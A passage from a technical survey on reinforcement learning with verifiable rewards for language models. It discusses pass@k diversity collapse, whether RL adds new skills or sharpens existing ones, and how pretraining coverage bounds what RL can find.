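Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real discoveries. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which can harm its performance on other problems.

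The researchers followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but more problems were lost. Chance could account for part of this, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, after which pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training had no correct answers to reinforce and could only make the sampled wrong answers less probable.

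Much of the loss in pass@256 came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A method that gives more weight to rarely solved problems avoided this loss. It beat the base model's pass@256 by at most 0.4 points on three of four benchmarks, but by ten points on the fourth, AIME 2025, where ten points is three of 30 problems.

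*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. It can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

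Studies of models' internal workings are also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features connected with reasoning that appeared only during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final choice of output but left its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely the same. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

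Most of these experiments used small open models and short training runs, so they don't establish a limit on what larger runs can discover. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration might change their result.

### Coverage from pretraining

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses what the base model contributes. It treats prompts as IID and defines a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of giving an answer to the base model's probability of giving the same answer. If the best policy nearly always gives an answer that the base model produces once in a million attempts, C is about a million.

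In principle, an algorithm that explores cleverly can learn from few checked answers even if C is very large, but it still has to find informative answers to check. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove that any algorithm in their framework must sample on the order of C answers from the model, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. Poor coverage therefore increases computing time even when the algorithm needs few checked answers.

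Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can rely on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. In the 20-step example, if each step were one token, the relevant ratio would fall from about a million to two.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces coverage. They measure coverage by how often an answer drawn from the training data is at least N times less probable under the model than under the data distribution. They prove that keeping this share small is necessary and sufficient for success when a checker picks the best of about N answers. The usual measure of pretraining, the average error in predicting the next token, can be misleading because a model may improve on common answers while getting worse on rare ones. In their experiments on a graph problem, the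 average error kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

Their theory assumes that the pretraining data already contain good answers to the task. If not, somebody has to supply them. In one experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text operations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up on worked examples raised accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%, with half as much training text.

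A base model thus partly substitutes for Langford's "known optimal state distribution". In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and sampling from the base model sometimes reaches the states that occur in a good answer. The coefficient C has the same form as the ratio in Kakade and Langford's bound for conservative policy iteration. That ratio compares the states the best policy visits with the states the learner starts from.

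The assumption about the base model is much weaker than Langford's, though. The model only has to give good answers some reasonable probability, whereas policy search by dynamic programming needs distributions close to the best policy's. Nobody knows the coverage in advance, and Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that it cannot be estimated in general because the distribution behind the training data is unknown. Where a program can check answers, developers can at least sample the base model and see whether it ever succeeds. One success shows that the model can produce a correct answer, but after 256 samples with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.
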